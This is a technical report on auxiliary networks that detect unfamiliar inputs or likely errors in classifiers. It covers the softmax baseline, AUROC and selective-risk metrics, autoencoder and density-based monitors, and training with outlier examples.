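# Auxiliary neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs or answer where a main network fails

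## What auxiliary networks are meant to do and how they are scored

An auxiliary network is a neural network, or a trained part of one, that checks or supplements the answers of another network. That other network, called the main network, does the task itself, such as naming the object in a photograph or sorting news stories by subject. Some auxiliary networks are monitors, which score each input or answer and flag those whose score passes a threshold. Others are specialists, which answer a subset of inputs, usually those the main network handles poorly. A system with specialists also needs a gate, which is a rule or another network that selects which answer to use.

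Classifiers need a way to detect unfamiliar inputs because they otherwise assign one of their training classes to everything they receive. Developers train them on labelled examples from a fixed set of classes and assume that later inputs will come from the same distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Without a way to abstain, the network labels a face as a dish. Research on classifiers that can abstain is much older than deep learning, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) put its age at about sixty years.

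### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is given three pictures. The first shows an airplane. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that the network may label the airplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. The second is a badly blurred dog, which the network still labels "dog". The third is a sharp photograph of a dog, much like those in the training set, but the network labels it "cat".

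The airplane and the blurred dog are unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. The ordinary dog is in-distribution. The two wrong answers were for the airplane and the ordinary dog, so an unfamiliar input does not always get a wrong answer, and a familiar one does not always get a right answer. This gives four possible combinations.

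| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Ordinary dog, labelled "dog": no alarm needed | Ordinary dog, labelled "cat": an error detector should flag it, an OOD detector should not |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Blurred dog, labelled "dog": an OOD detector may flag it, an error detector should not | Airplane, labelled "cat": both should flag it |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call the first property the outlier label and the second the failure label. They illustrate these with a hypothetical classifier of apes and bears, tested on eight images. Two show apes of breeds missing from the training set, one shows a meerkat, and one a house number. The classifier can only get the meerkat and the house number wrong. Whether it labelled the unfamiliar apes "ape" is a matter of fact,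 but whether they count as outliers is a matter of opinion, because nobody has fixed how much variation the training distribution includes.

Failure labels have a drawback too, because they apply to only one main network. If adding a monitor changes that network, the set of failures also changes. A monitor that makes the main network slightly less accurate can even get a better detection score if the new errors are easy to spot.

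The right-hand column of the table matters for preventing wrong answers. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey for builders of robots and vehicles, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by the incorrect predictions they catch, since some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Much of the research has instead tested whether monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, the bottom row. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned for OOD detection generally do less well at detecting errors. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful to a developer who wants to collect examples of new object categories, whether or not the main network answers correctly.

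### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The blurred dog and the airplane are unfamiliar in different ways. Blur is a covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves their labels valid. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write this as P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x) while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x), where x is the input and y its label. Fog, camera noise and a switch from photographs to cartoons are also covariate shifts. The airplane is a semantic shift, meaning that it belongs to a class for which the main network has no label. Formally, the test and training classes do not overlap. Better training on cats and dogs might help the network cope with more blur, but it would not add "airplane" to the labels the network can choose from.

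*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes because they can occur separately or together. A pencil sketch of an airplane would lie far out on both. The border between the shifts is less clear than the formulas suggest. Suppose a network trained on dogs and vehicles receives an image of a cat. By the network's labels the cat is a new class, but if the network has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is only an unusual animal. To isolate semantic shift in a test set, Yang and colleagues had to choose 637 classes by hand, with 31,807 images in all, and avoid pairs such as viola and violin that people can hardly tell apart in a photograph.

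The shifts a detector should flag depend on the application. Developers usually want an image classifier to keep working under covariate shift, which is why OOD detection mainly targets new classes, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. They make an exception for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where a cautious system might answer only inputs that closely match its training data. In other applications, reacting to harmless changes is a drawback. In one example from *ImageNet-OOD*, zooming a picture of an ostrich left the main network's answer unchanged but moved the picture down two OOD detectors' rankings by 38.4% and 39.6%.

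In this report, "semantic shift" always means new classes, but terms vary between papers. Ferreira and colleagues use "semantic shift" only for known classes in an unusual form, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training pictures were taken in summer, and call a new class a "novelty".

### Three things an auxiliary network can produce

A developer can train an auxiliary network to produce a familiarity score, a forecast of the main network's error, or a better answer. The familiarity score should separate the rows of the table. It should be high for both ordinary dogs and low for the airplane, regardless of the main network's answer. The error forecast should separate the columns, flagging the ordinary dog labelled "cat" but not a correctly labelled blurred dog. To learn this, the auxiliary network needs examples of the main network's right and wrong answers.

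A specialist attempts the task itself. One trained on hard photographs of dogs might correct the third picture, and one trained on blurred photographs might take over when the camera is out of focus. Neither can help with the airplane, because neither has the right label to give. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point about recovery in general: after an alarm about a new class, the system has to stop, slow down or call a person, and this step should not depend on getting a better estimate. The three outputs are therefore poor substitutes for one another, and a system that must handle all three pictures may need more than one of them.

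An auxiliary network may be separate from the main network, with its own weights and the raw input as its input. It may also be a branch, a few extra layers that read the main network's internal features (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, built an early branch, which they called an abnormality module. They trained a classifier together with a decoder that reconstructs the input, froze those layers, and then trained further layers on clean and artificially distorted examples to output a single score for how normal the input is. A branch needs little extra computation because it reuses the main network's features, but it is limited to the information those features retain.

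### The softmax baseline

The same paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel is better known for a method that needs no auxiliary network at all. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k and p_k is the resulting probability. If the cat-or-dog network gives "dog" a logit of 2 and "cat" a logit of 0, the probability of "dog" is about 0.88. If the logit for "dog" rises to 4, the probability rises to about 0.98. The softmax baseline uses the highest of these probabilities as the network's confidence and rejects the answer if that confidence is below a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that practitioners had used this rule for years. Hendrycks and Gimpel systematically tested how well it detects wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs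 in images, text and speech.

A network's confidence can be badly off as a probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They blame the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Confidence can still be useful to a monitor with a threshold, which relies only on ranking, because wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs tend to receive lower values than correct answers do.

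The ranking measures doubt about which label to choose. Li and colleagues object that this differs from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. They examined pictures to which several labels apply at once, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These pictures are in-distribution by construction, yet the network is highly uncertain about them, and confidence scores barely separated them from pictures of new classes. The opposite failure occurs when a network gives a confident label to a picture of an unfamiliar class, such as labelling an airplane "cat".

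Even so, a monitor is worth adding only if it beats this baseline, because the baseline uses numbers the main network has already computed, while an auxiliary network needs training data, training time and extra computation. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from the literature and found that none beat the baseline across a realistic range of failures.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR@95

Most monitors output a continuous score, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a decision. A stricter threshold catches more bad cases but also rejects more good ones. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a monitor ranks a random bad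 case as more suspect than a random good one.

Suppose three correct answers have confidence 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong answers have 0.80 and 0.60. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The exception is 0.70 against 0.80. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

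Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax baseline detected errors with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.93 on small colour images in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 0.87 on similar images in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). For detecting the random noise that received 91% confidence, the AUROC was still 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence. The AUROC fell to 0.61 for a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, when the unfamiliar inputs were weblog sentences in a similar style.

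Rounding can make the baseline look weaker than it is, and a new monitor look better by comparison. Jaeger and colleagues found that at ordinary 32-bit precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For one accurate network on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit precision raised the baseline's AUROC for error detection from 0.86 to 0.95.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures a monitor's performance at a single threshold. It is the share of bad cases that the monitor accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of good cases, so lower is better. Li and colleagues measured it for several scores based on logits, including the softmax baseline, on 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. The average was over 60%, so most unfamiliar pictures passed as familiar at that threshold.

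FPR@95 depends on which class is treated as "positive". The definition above uses good cases, as Li and colleagues do. If bad cases were positive instead, the threshold would be set to catch 95% of them, and the false positives would be good cases flagged as bad. The two numbers can be very different. AUROC is the same under either choice, provided the sign of the score is also flipped. Another common measure, AUPR, does depend on the choice. It is the area under a curve of precision (the share of selected cases that are positive) against recall (the share of positive cases selected). On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUPR of 100% with correct answers as positive and 43% with errors as positive, for the same monitor on the same data. Random guessing would score 95% and 5%, because only about one answer in twenty is wrong.

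How rare errors are also matters in use. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a threshold that rejects 5% of the correct ones raises about 48 false alarms, so nearly half the alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every error.

Readers also have to check what a paper means by "in-distribution". Yang and colleagues warn that some papers on failure detection apply the term only to images that the main network classifies correctly. By that definition, the ordinary dog that the network labels "cat" is OOD.

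### Coverage, selective risk and failure coverage

AUROC measures only ranking, but a user of the whole system wants to know how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. Coverage is the share of inputs that the main network is allowed to answer, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv define both with a selection function g(x), which is 1 when the system accepts the answer and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g(x), and selective risk is the average of error times g(x), divided by coverage. Failure coverage is the share of the main network's failures that an auxiliary network flags or answers correctly.

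Suppose the main network receives ten inputs and gets two wrong. Monitor A rejects three inputs, including one of the two the network got wrong. Monitor B also rejects three, including both of those two.

| | Coverage | Selective risk | Failure coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 2/10 (20%) | 0% |
| Monitor A | 70% | 1/7 (14%) | 50% |
| Monitor B | 70% | 0% | 100% |

A monitor that rejected three inputs at random would, on average, catch 30% of the errors and leave the selective risk at 20%. Failure coverage therefore means little without coverage beside it, and a monitor that rejects everything has a failure coverage of 100%. For a monitor that only rejects, one equation ties the measures together:

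selective risk = (original error rate × (1 − failure coverage)) / coverage

For monitor A this is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 1/7.

Moving the threshold traces out a risk-coverage curve. A developer can choose a point on it by fixing the highest acceptable risk and maximising coverage, or by fixing the lowest acceptable coverage and minimising risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both options formally. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach with the softmax baseline. Their CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With a target risk of 1%, they obtained a test error of 0.92% while still answering 78.6% of the images, which by the equation above means a failure coverage of almost 90%. Their procedure comes with a statistical guarantee that the risk stays under its bound, but the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution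 as the sample used to set the threshold, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs such as the airplane.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, the selective risk averaged over the whole curve, because it reflects both the main network's accuracy and the monitor's ranking. Using AURC instead of AUROC can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, an auxiliary network that estimates the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC than a variant of the softmax baseline that averages many passes through a network with randomly disabled units. The averaging also made the main network more accurate, and the variant had the better AURC, at 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3%.

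Unfamiliar inputs complicate the scoring. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each input two scores with separate thresholds, one for familiarity and one for the likely correctness of the answer, and accept it only if it passes both. They count every accepted OOD input as an error, but calculate coverage over in-distribution inputs alone. If two airplanes are added to the ten inputs above and monitor B misses one, it accepts seven correct answers and one airplane, so its selective risk rises from zero to 1/8. Coverage is still 70% by their definition, but 67% as a share of all twelve inputs. Failure coverage drops to 75% because the monitor catches three of the four failures.

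## Monitors that test whether an input can be reconstructed

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it, which is one way to measure how familiar the input is to another network. Its first half, the encoder, turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, tries to recover the input from that list. Training requires familiar inputs but no labels, and it adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error, which is usually the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt copy. An autoencoder used as a monitor raises an alarm when this error passes a threshold.

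### Why the hidden layer has to be narrow

An autoencoder's hidden layer represents the input with fewer numbers than the input has. If the layer had as many units as the input, the network could learn to copy every input with low reconstruction error. A narrower layer forces the network to rely on patterns that the training inputs share.

Suppose every training input is a pair of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), and the hidden layer has a single unit. The encoder can store the average of the two numbers and the decoder can output it twice, which reconstructs every training pair exactly. The unequal pair (3, 1) has an average of 2, so the decoder outputs (2, 2), and the squared differences between input and output add up to 2.

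Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that a linear autoencoder with N hidden units learns the first N principal components of its training data, the directions in which the data vary most. The autoencoder drops any part of a new input that lies outside those directions, and the reconstruction error measures the size of that part.

However, the pair (100, 100) is also reconstructed exactly, although it is far from every training pair. Reconstruction error measures how much an input departs from the pattern of the training data, so it can be low for an unfamiliar input that fits the pattern.

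### Pomerleau's driving network

Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, applied the idea to a network that steered Navlab, a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The main network passed a camera image of 30 rows by 32 columns through a small hidden layer to 30 output units, which encoded the steering direction. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs, the encoder output array, with one unit for each of the 960 pixels, and trained the network to steer correctly and reproduce the image at the same time. Both sets of outputs take their input from the same hidden units, so this monitor is a branch of the main network. For training, the camera collected several hundred images while a person drove the vehicle for about three minutes, over a quarter to half a mile of road.

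On a new road, Pomerleau compared each image I with its reconstruction R by their correlation:

ρ(I, R) = (mean(I·R) − mean(I) × mean(R)) / (σ_I × σ_R)

Here mean(I·R) is the average of the pixel-by-pixel products, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the pixel values in each image. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. He preferred correlation to ordinary distance because correlation ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which can arise even on a familiar road. For example, an image with pixel values 1, 2 and 3 has a correlation of 1 with a reconstruction whose values are 2, 4 and 6.

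Pomerleau tested the monitor on a quarter-mile stretch that starts as a one-lane path and becomes a two-lane street. At each point he measured the steering error as the difference between the network's turn and a human driver's. The steering error and the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92. Where the road resembled the training images, the network reconstructed the image closely and steered accurately. At a fork and on the two-lane section, the reconstruction was poor and the steering was wrong.

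This result comes from one network on one short stretch of road. Much of the correlation may come from the change from one lane to two, which raised both the reconstruction error and the steering error, so the result is weaker evidence that reconstruction error can rank the smaller steering mistakes a network makes on familiar road. Later researchers tested autoencoder monitors more widely in driving simulators.

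Pomerleau's vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction was good, and a sharp rise in error near a junction marked on a rough map helped the system work out its position. He also ran several networks in parallel, each trained on a different type of road, and the system steered with whichever reconstructed its input best. A network trained on one-lane roads had a low reconstruction error on one-lane images and a high error on two-lane images, and a network trained on two-lane roads showed the reverse. The system drove Navlab on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

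This gate has two advantages over methods that train the networks and the gate together. A developer can train each specialist alone and add it later without retraining the others. The score is also absolute, so the system can detect that no specialist suits the road when all of them rebuild the image badly, whereas a gate that only compares specialists would still choose one.

Pomerleau attributes the method's success to the network's small number of hidden units and its training on a narrow range of situations. A possible drawback, he notes, is that the reconstruction task makes the hidden units encode everything in the image, including details irrelevant to steering. He had seen no harm from this in his tests. He suggested using separate hidden units for each task if this became a problem, but he did not know whether the score would then still predict steering errors. The abstract of the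 journal version, *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (Pomerleau, 1994), still limits the claim to "a restricted class" of networks.

### Estimating the density of training data

A monitor that counts nearby training examples would catch the pair (100, 100). Leonard, Kramer and Ungar published such a design in 1992 as the validity index network. In their patent on it, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, they split reliability into whether there was enough training data near the input and how well the network fits the data there.

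The main network is a radial basis function network. Each hidden unit h has a centre in the space of possible inputs, and its activation a_h falls from 1 towards 0 along a bell curve as the input moves away from that centre. A clustering algorithm places the centres among the training examples. Each unit then gets a local density d_h, based on the number of training examples in its region and the region's volume. For a new input x, the network computes:

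d(x) = Σ_h a_h d_h / (Σ_h a_h + 1 − max_h a_h)

Near a centre, the largest activation is close to 1, so the last two terms cancel and d(x) is a weighted average of the local densities. Far from every centre, all the activations approach zero, the denominator approaches 1, and d(x) falls to zero.

The network also estimates its own error. Each unit stores the spread of the errors that similar networks made on nearby examples left out of their training. The unit uses this spread to calculate a 95% confidence limit, and the network averages the limits, weighting each by its unit's activation. Far from the training data, this average approaches the nearest unit's limit instead of growing, so the error estimate is meaningful only where the training data is dense enough. None of these extra outputs requires further training.

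In one example, Kramer and colleagues trained a network on 114 measurements from a simulated hour in a chemical reactor. Its inputs were 13 recent temperature and concentration readings. In a second simulation, the feed temperature rose by 1.5 degrees per minute after minute 15, and the network's predictions became inaccurate at minute 22. The density fell below its lowest training value at about the same time. A simpler measure, the largest activation of any unit, fell below its threshold only after minute 30. This delay matters because above 434 kelvin a hotter feed reduces the amount of product instead of increasing it, so a controller using the network would correct in the wrong direction.

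Both tests of the density measure in real-valued prediction used simulated data with few input variables. A camera image has thousands of pixel values, and no realistic training set fills that space densely enough for counts of near neighbours to be very informative. The confidence limits also can't be calculated for classifiers, because class labels don't specify the probability the network should have given.

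### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel applied reconstruction to deep classifiers with the abnormality module, the branch described earlier that receives a classifier's features and a decoder's output. The module subtracts the reconstruction from the input and squares each difference. Its scoring layers can weight some pixels' errors more than others.

For speech, they trained these layers on clean recordings and on recordings with artificial white, brown or pink noise, which differ in how much of their energy is at low frequencies. They tested the module on recordings mixed with real background noise, such as car or restaurant noise, and on Chinese speech. Its average AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the softmax baseline. For restaurant noise, it was 0.95 compared with 0.68. On handwritten digits, where they trained the module on blurred, rotated and noisy digits, its average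 was 1.00 after rounding, compared with 0.93 for the baseline.

The speech network misclassified 29.69% of clean sound frames and 30.43% of distorted ones. Because the noise had almost no effect on accuracy, detecting it would do little to catch wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel regard sensitivity to this noise as a strength, since a developer may want to know that the inputs have changed even when the answers have not. Their comparison leaves unclear how much reconstruction contributes, because the module learned from distorted examples and the softmax baseline did not.

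### Watchdog networks

A group at Baylor University built several autoencoder monitors, which they call watchdogs. In *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, Bui and Marks (2020) set a threshold on the root mean squared error of the reconstruction and note that the threshold depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. Some of the group's designs use a separate autoencoder, while others attach one to the classifier. This choice affects which failures the two networks share.

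In *Cascade Watchdog*, Amigo Galán, Bui and Marks (2021) gave 10,000 small pictures of clothing to an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. It flagged 9,347 and missed 653. They passed those 653 to a second network, a binary classifier that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The pictures that got past both networks contained angles, ovals and strokes like those in handwriting, so the autoencoder could rebuild them from patterns it had learned for digits.

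Bui, Amigo and Marks (2021), in *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks*, used the same two-stage design to guard a classifier of 43 types of German traffic signs. Their test set mixed 12,600 images of signs with 20,000 pictures of animals, vehicles and other objects from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared each input with its reconstruction using structural similarity instead of squared error. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. They accepted inputs that scored at least 0.85.

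The four sample signs in the paper scored between 0.89 and 0.97. The four sample CIFAR pictures scored 0.75, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.86, so the autoencoder would accept one of them. To catch such cases, a generator creates images designed to score about 0.90, which the autoencoder would accept, and the binary classifier learns to reject them. The full system did much better on the mixed test set than the unguarded classifier, which is easy to beat because it cannot reject anything. Bui and colleagues did not compare the watchdog with the softmax baseline.

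### A score that combines reconstruction and confidence

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, made that comparison, along with ten other methods. Their score combines an autoencoder's reconstruction error with the main network's softmax probabilities to estimate the chance that an answer is correct:

score = p_ĉ × Σ_c p_c q_c

Here p_c is the main network's probability for class c, and ĉ is the class it chose. q_c estimates the probability that an image of class c with this reconstruction error is familiar, based on the average and spread of errors on held-out familiar images of that class. The sum is therefore an overall estimate of familiarity. If the main network gives its answer a probability of 0.95, the score is about 0.86 when the familiarity estimate is 0.9 and about 0.10 when it is 0.1. Pohland and Tomlin adjust one constant in q_c so that the average score on held-out images matches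 the main network's accuracy on them.

The formula estimates the probability that the image is familiar and the answer is right. This probability is a lower bound on the probability that the answer is right, because it excludes correct answers to unfamiliar images, such as the blurred dog labelled "dog".

The score was tested on three sets of images with different kinds of unfamiliar content. The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly answered images from unfamiliar images and from familiar images that were answered wrongly.

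| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Correct vs unfamiliar: PaRCE | Correct vs unfamiliar: softmax | Correct vs wrong: PaRCE | Correct vs wrong: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lunar surface | Astronauts and structures | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Speed-limit signs from 30 km/h | 20 km/h signs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Woods and grass in a park | The park's pavilion | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

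Reconstruction helped most where the unfamiliar images contained new objects or places. Where they showed 20 km/h signs, which look much like the other signs, the combined score only matched the baseline. At detecting wrong answers to familiar images, the combined score was worse than the baseline on two of the three sets and no better on the third. One would expect this from a familiarity score, because an ordinary dog labelled "cat" can be as easy to reconstruct as any other dog.

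Reconstruction error can still help predict wrong answers when they are caused by images that look unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, pixelation or noise of familiar images. They compared changes that left the main network at least 90% accurate with changes that cut its accuracy below 50%. Their score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, while the softmax baseline reached 0.80 on the signs and 0.57 on the other two sets.

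### Unfamiliar inputs that are easy to rebuild

All these monitors assume that an unfamiliar input will be hard to reconstruct. This assumption failed for the pictures of clothing that resembled digits, and it can fail more often with a more powerful network, which can learn general skills that also work on unfamiliar inputs. An autoencoder trained only on detailed photographs may easily reconstruct a plain grey square, because the square contains little information.

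Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. This type of modern image generator learns to remove noise from pictures. When they added noise to photographs of textures, a kind of image on which it had never trained, it often restored them accurately. Its training loss worked fairly well as a familiarity score on photographs of plants and animals from another collection, but failed badly on the textures. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to networks that rely more on local relations between pixels than on what a picture shows. Pomerleau's conditions of few hidden units and narrow training limit a network's ability to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs, but modern image generators meet neither condition.

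### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Some generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, can also assign a probability density, called a likelihood, to any input. A monitor that flags inputs with low likelihood may miss unfamiliar ones, although this method seems more principled than measuring reconstruction error. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that deep generative models can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

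This can happen, for example, when familiar inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The unfamiliar inputs cluster around zero, where the familiar density is highest. A monitor that flags low density then has an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than chance, even though its model of the familiar data is perfect.

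Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Likelihood ratios.** Ren and colleagues (2019) train a second model on distorted inputs so that it captures mainly background statistics. They divide the first model's likelihood by the second's, which cancels much of what the two have in common.
- **Complexity corrections.** Serrà and colleagues (2019) adjust the likelihood for the simplicity of an image, measured by how small a file a standard compression program can make of it. Simple images otherwise tend to receive high likelihoods.
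- **Typicality tests.** Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) check whether the likelihood is close to the usual value for training data. Such a test rejects inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones.

### Why a perfect density model is not the best detector

Li and colleagues argue that the density of familiar data is the wrong quantity to measure. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to p_out(x) / p_in(x), where p_out is the density of unfamiliar inputs and p_in is the density of familiar ones. A model of familiar data estimates only p_in(x).

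They illustrate this with familiar inputs from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs from N(2, 1). The AUROC of each score follows from a short calculation. The exact density of familiar inputs falls equally on both sides of zero, so a monitor that uses it ranks inputs by their distance from zero. Its AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input U is farther from zero than a random familiar input F. This happens when U − F and U + F have the same sign. The two quantities are independent, and each has mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from N(0, 1) is below z. The probability that both are positive or both negative is:

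0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

The likelihood ratio is p_out(x) / p_in(x) = exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so it ranks inputs in order of x. Its AUROC is the probability that U is greater than F, or 0.921. The density score is less accurate because it gives −2 and 2 the same score, even though an input at 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while an input at −2 is about 400 times less likely.

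A deliberately wrong model can do better than the exact one. If the monitor uses the density of N(μ, 1) as its model of familiar inputs, the same calculation gives the following results.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Density with μ = 1 | 0.500 |
| Density with μ = 0, the exact model | 0.855 |
| Density with μ = −1 | 0.919 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.921 |

Li and colleagues point out that detection keeps improving as μ goes to minus infinity, even though the model's fit to the familiar data becomes arbitrarily bad. Moving μ by the same amount in the other direction makes the monitor no better than chance. A developer who does not know where the unfamiliar inputs lie cannot tell which way to move μ.

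Density also depends on how the developer represents the data. Suppose the developer replaces each x with its percentile among familiar inputs. This loses no information, but the density of familiar inputs is now the same everywhere, so it cannot rank inputs and its AUROC falls to 0.5. The likelihood ratio does not change, so its AUROC stays at 0.921.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in image models. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, using features from a trained classifier. As they made these models cruder, the fit to familiar images got worse but the detection of new classes improved. They also trained generative models of various sizes on photographs of faces and used the likelihoods to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that fit worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

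A density model captures some detail that is irrelevant to the user's purpose. In another of their examples, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of every breed would rate any dog as far more suspect than any cat, which doesn't help a user who wants to detect airplanes.

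Typicality tests also require a choice about which features matter, and the familiar data do not determine that choice. For example, if a point has d coordinates, each drawn from N(0, 1), and d is large, its distance from the origin is almost always close to √d. By this measure the origin is highly atypical, even though the density is highest there. If the test uses the average of the coordinates instead, the origin is perfectly typical, and the point (1, 1, …, 1), whose distance from the origin is exactly √d, is highly atypical.

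Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. In the example above, ranking by x has an AUROC of 0.921 against N(2, 1) but only 0.079 against N(−2, 1). Unlike Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues attribute likelihood's failure on images mainly to errors in the learned models. Dog photographs and airplane photographs hardly overlap as sets of images, so an exact density for dog photographs should be close to zero for every airplane photograph. The example of Li and colleagues depends on two distributions that overlap.

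Better density estimates would help if Zhang and colleagues are right about images, but even small errors can make current models assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar ones. To use the likelihood ratio instead, a developer has to estimate p_out by making assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs or collecting examples of them.

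## Monitors trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs

A large, mixed set of photographs without cats or dogs can stand in for the unfamiliar pictures that the cat-or-dog network might receive, since nobody can collect every kind. Researchers call these stand-ins outliers.

### Three ways to use outliers

The simplest design is a separate classifier that outputs the probability that an input is familiar. It trains on the main network's training inputs, labeled familiar, and the outliers, labeled unfamiliar. It doesn't need the main network's class labels and leaves that network unchanged, so a developer can add it to a finished system.

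A second design gives the main network an extra class, "none of these". The cat-or-dog network then has three outputs, and the outliers have the label "none of these" during training. The monitor can raise an alarm when the extra class gets a high probability, or when neither "cat" nor "dog" does.

The third design, outlier exposure, keeps the original classes and trains the main network to be undecided about outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced it in 2018, using a loss that Lee and colleagues had proposed. The network minimises:

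L = mean over familiar (x, y) of [−log p(y|x)] + λ × mean over outliers x′ of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x′)]

Here K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The first term is the usual training loss for a classifier. The second is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. With natural logarithms, the second term is 1.97 if the network assigns probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to a picture of an airplane, and 0.69 if it assigns 0.5 and 0.5. After training, the monitor uses the highest class probability, as the softmax baseline does.

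### What the separate classifier learns

Suppose half of the separate classifier's training examples are familiar and half are outliers, and let q(x) be the probability of "familiar" that it gives to input x. Its average loss is:

½ ∫ [−p_in(x) log q(x) − p_out(x) log(1 − q(x))] dx

A classifier with unlimited flexibility and data can choose the best q at each x separately. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p_in / q = p_out / (1 − q), and therefore:

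q(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

This score increases with p_in / p_out, so it ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio without requiring a model of either density. If the unfamiliar inputs encountered in use follow the same distribution as the training outliers, no other score separates them better from familiar inputs. Changing the proportion of outliers in training multiplies the odds of "familiar" by a constant, which shifts the threshold but does not change the ranking.

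However, the score measures only how common an input is in the familiar data relative to the training outliers. An input with p_in = 0.001 and p_out = 0.00001 gets 0.001 / 0.00101, or about 0.99. The classifier rates this input as almost certainly familiar, although such inputs are rare in the familiar data, because they are even rarer among the outliers. If the outliers were mostly buildings and furniture, a photograph of a fox could easily get a high score for the same reason. An input with p_in = 0.1 and p_out = 0.4 gets only 0.2, although it is a hundred times as common in the familiar data as the first input.

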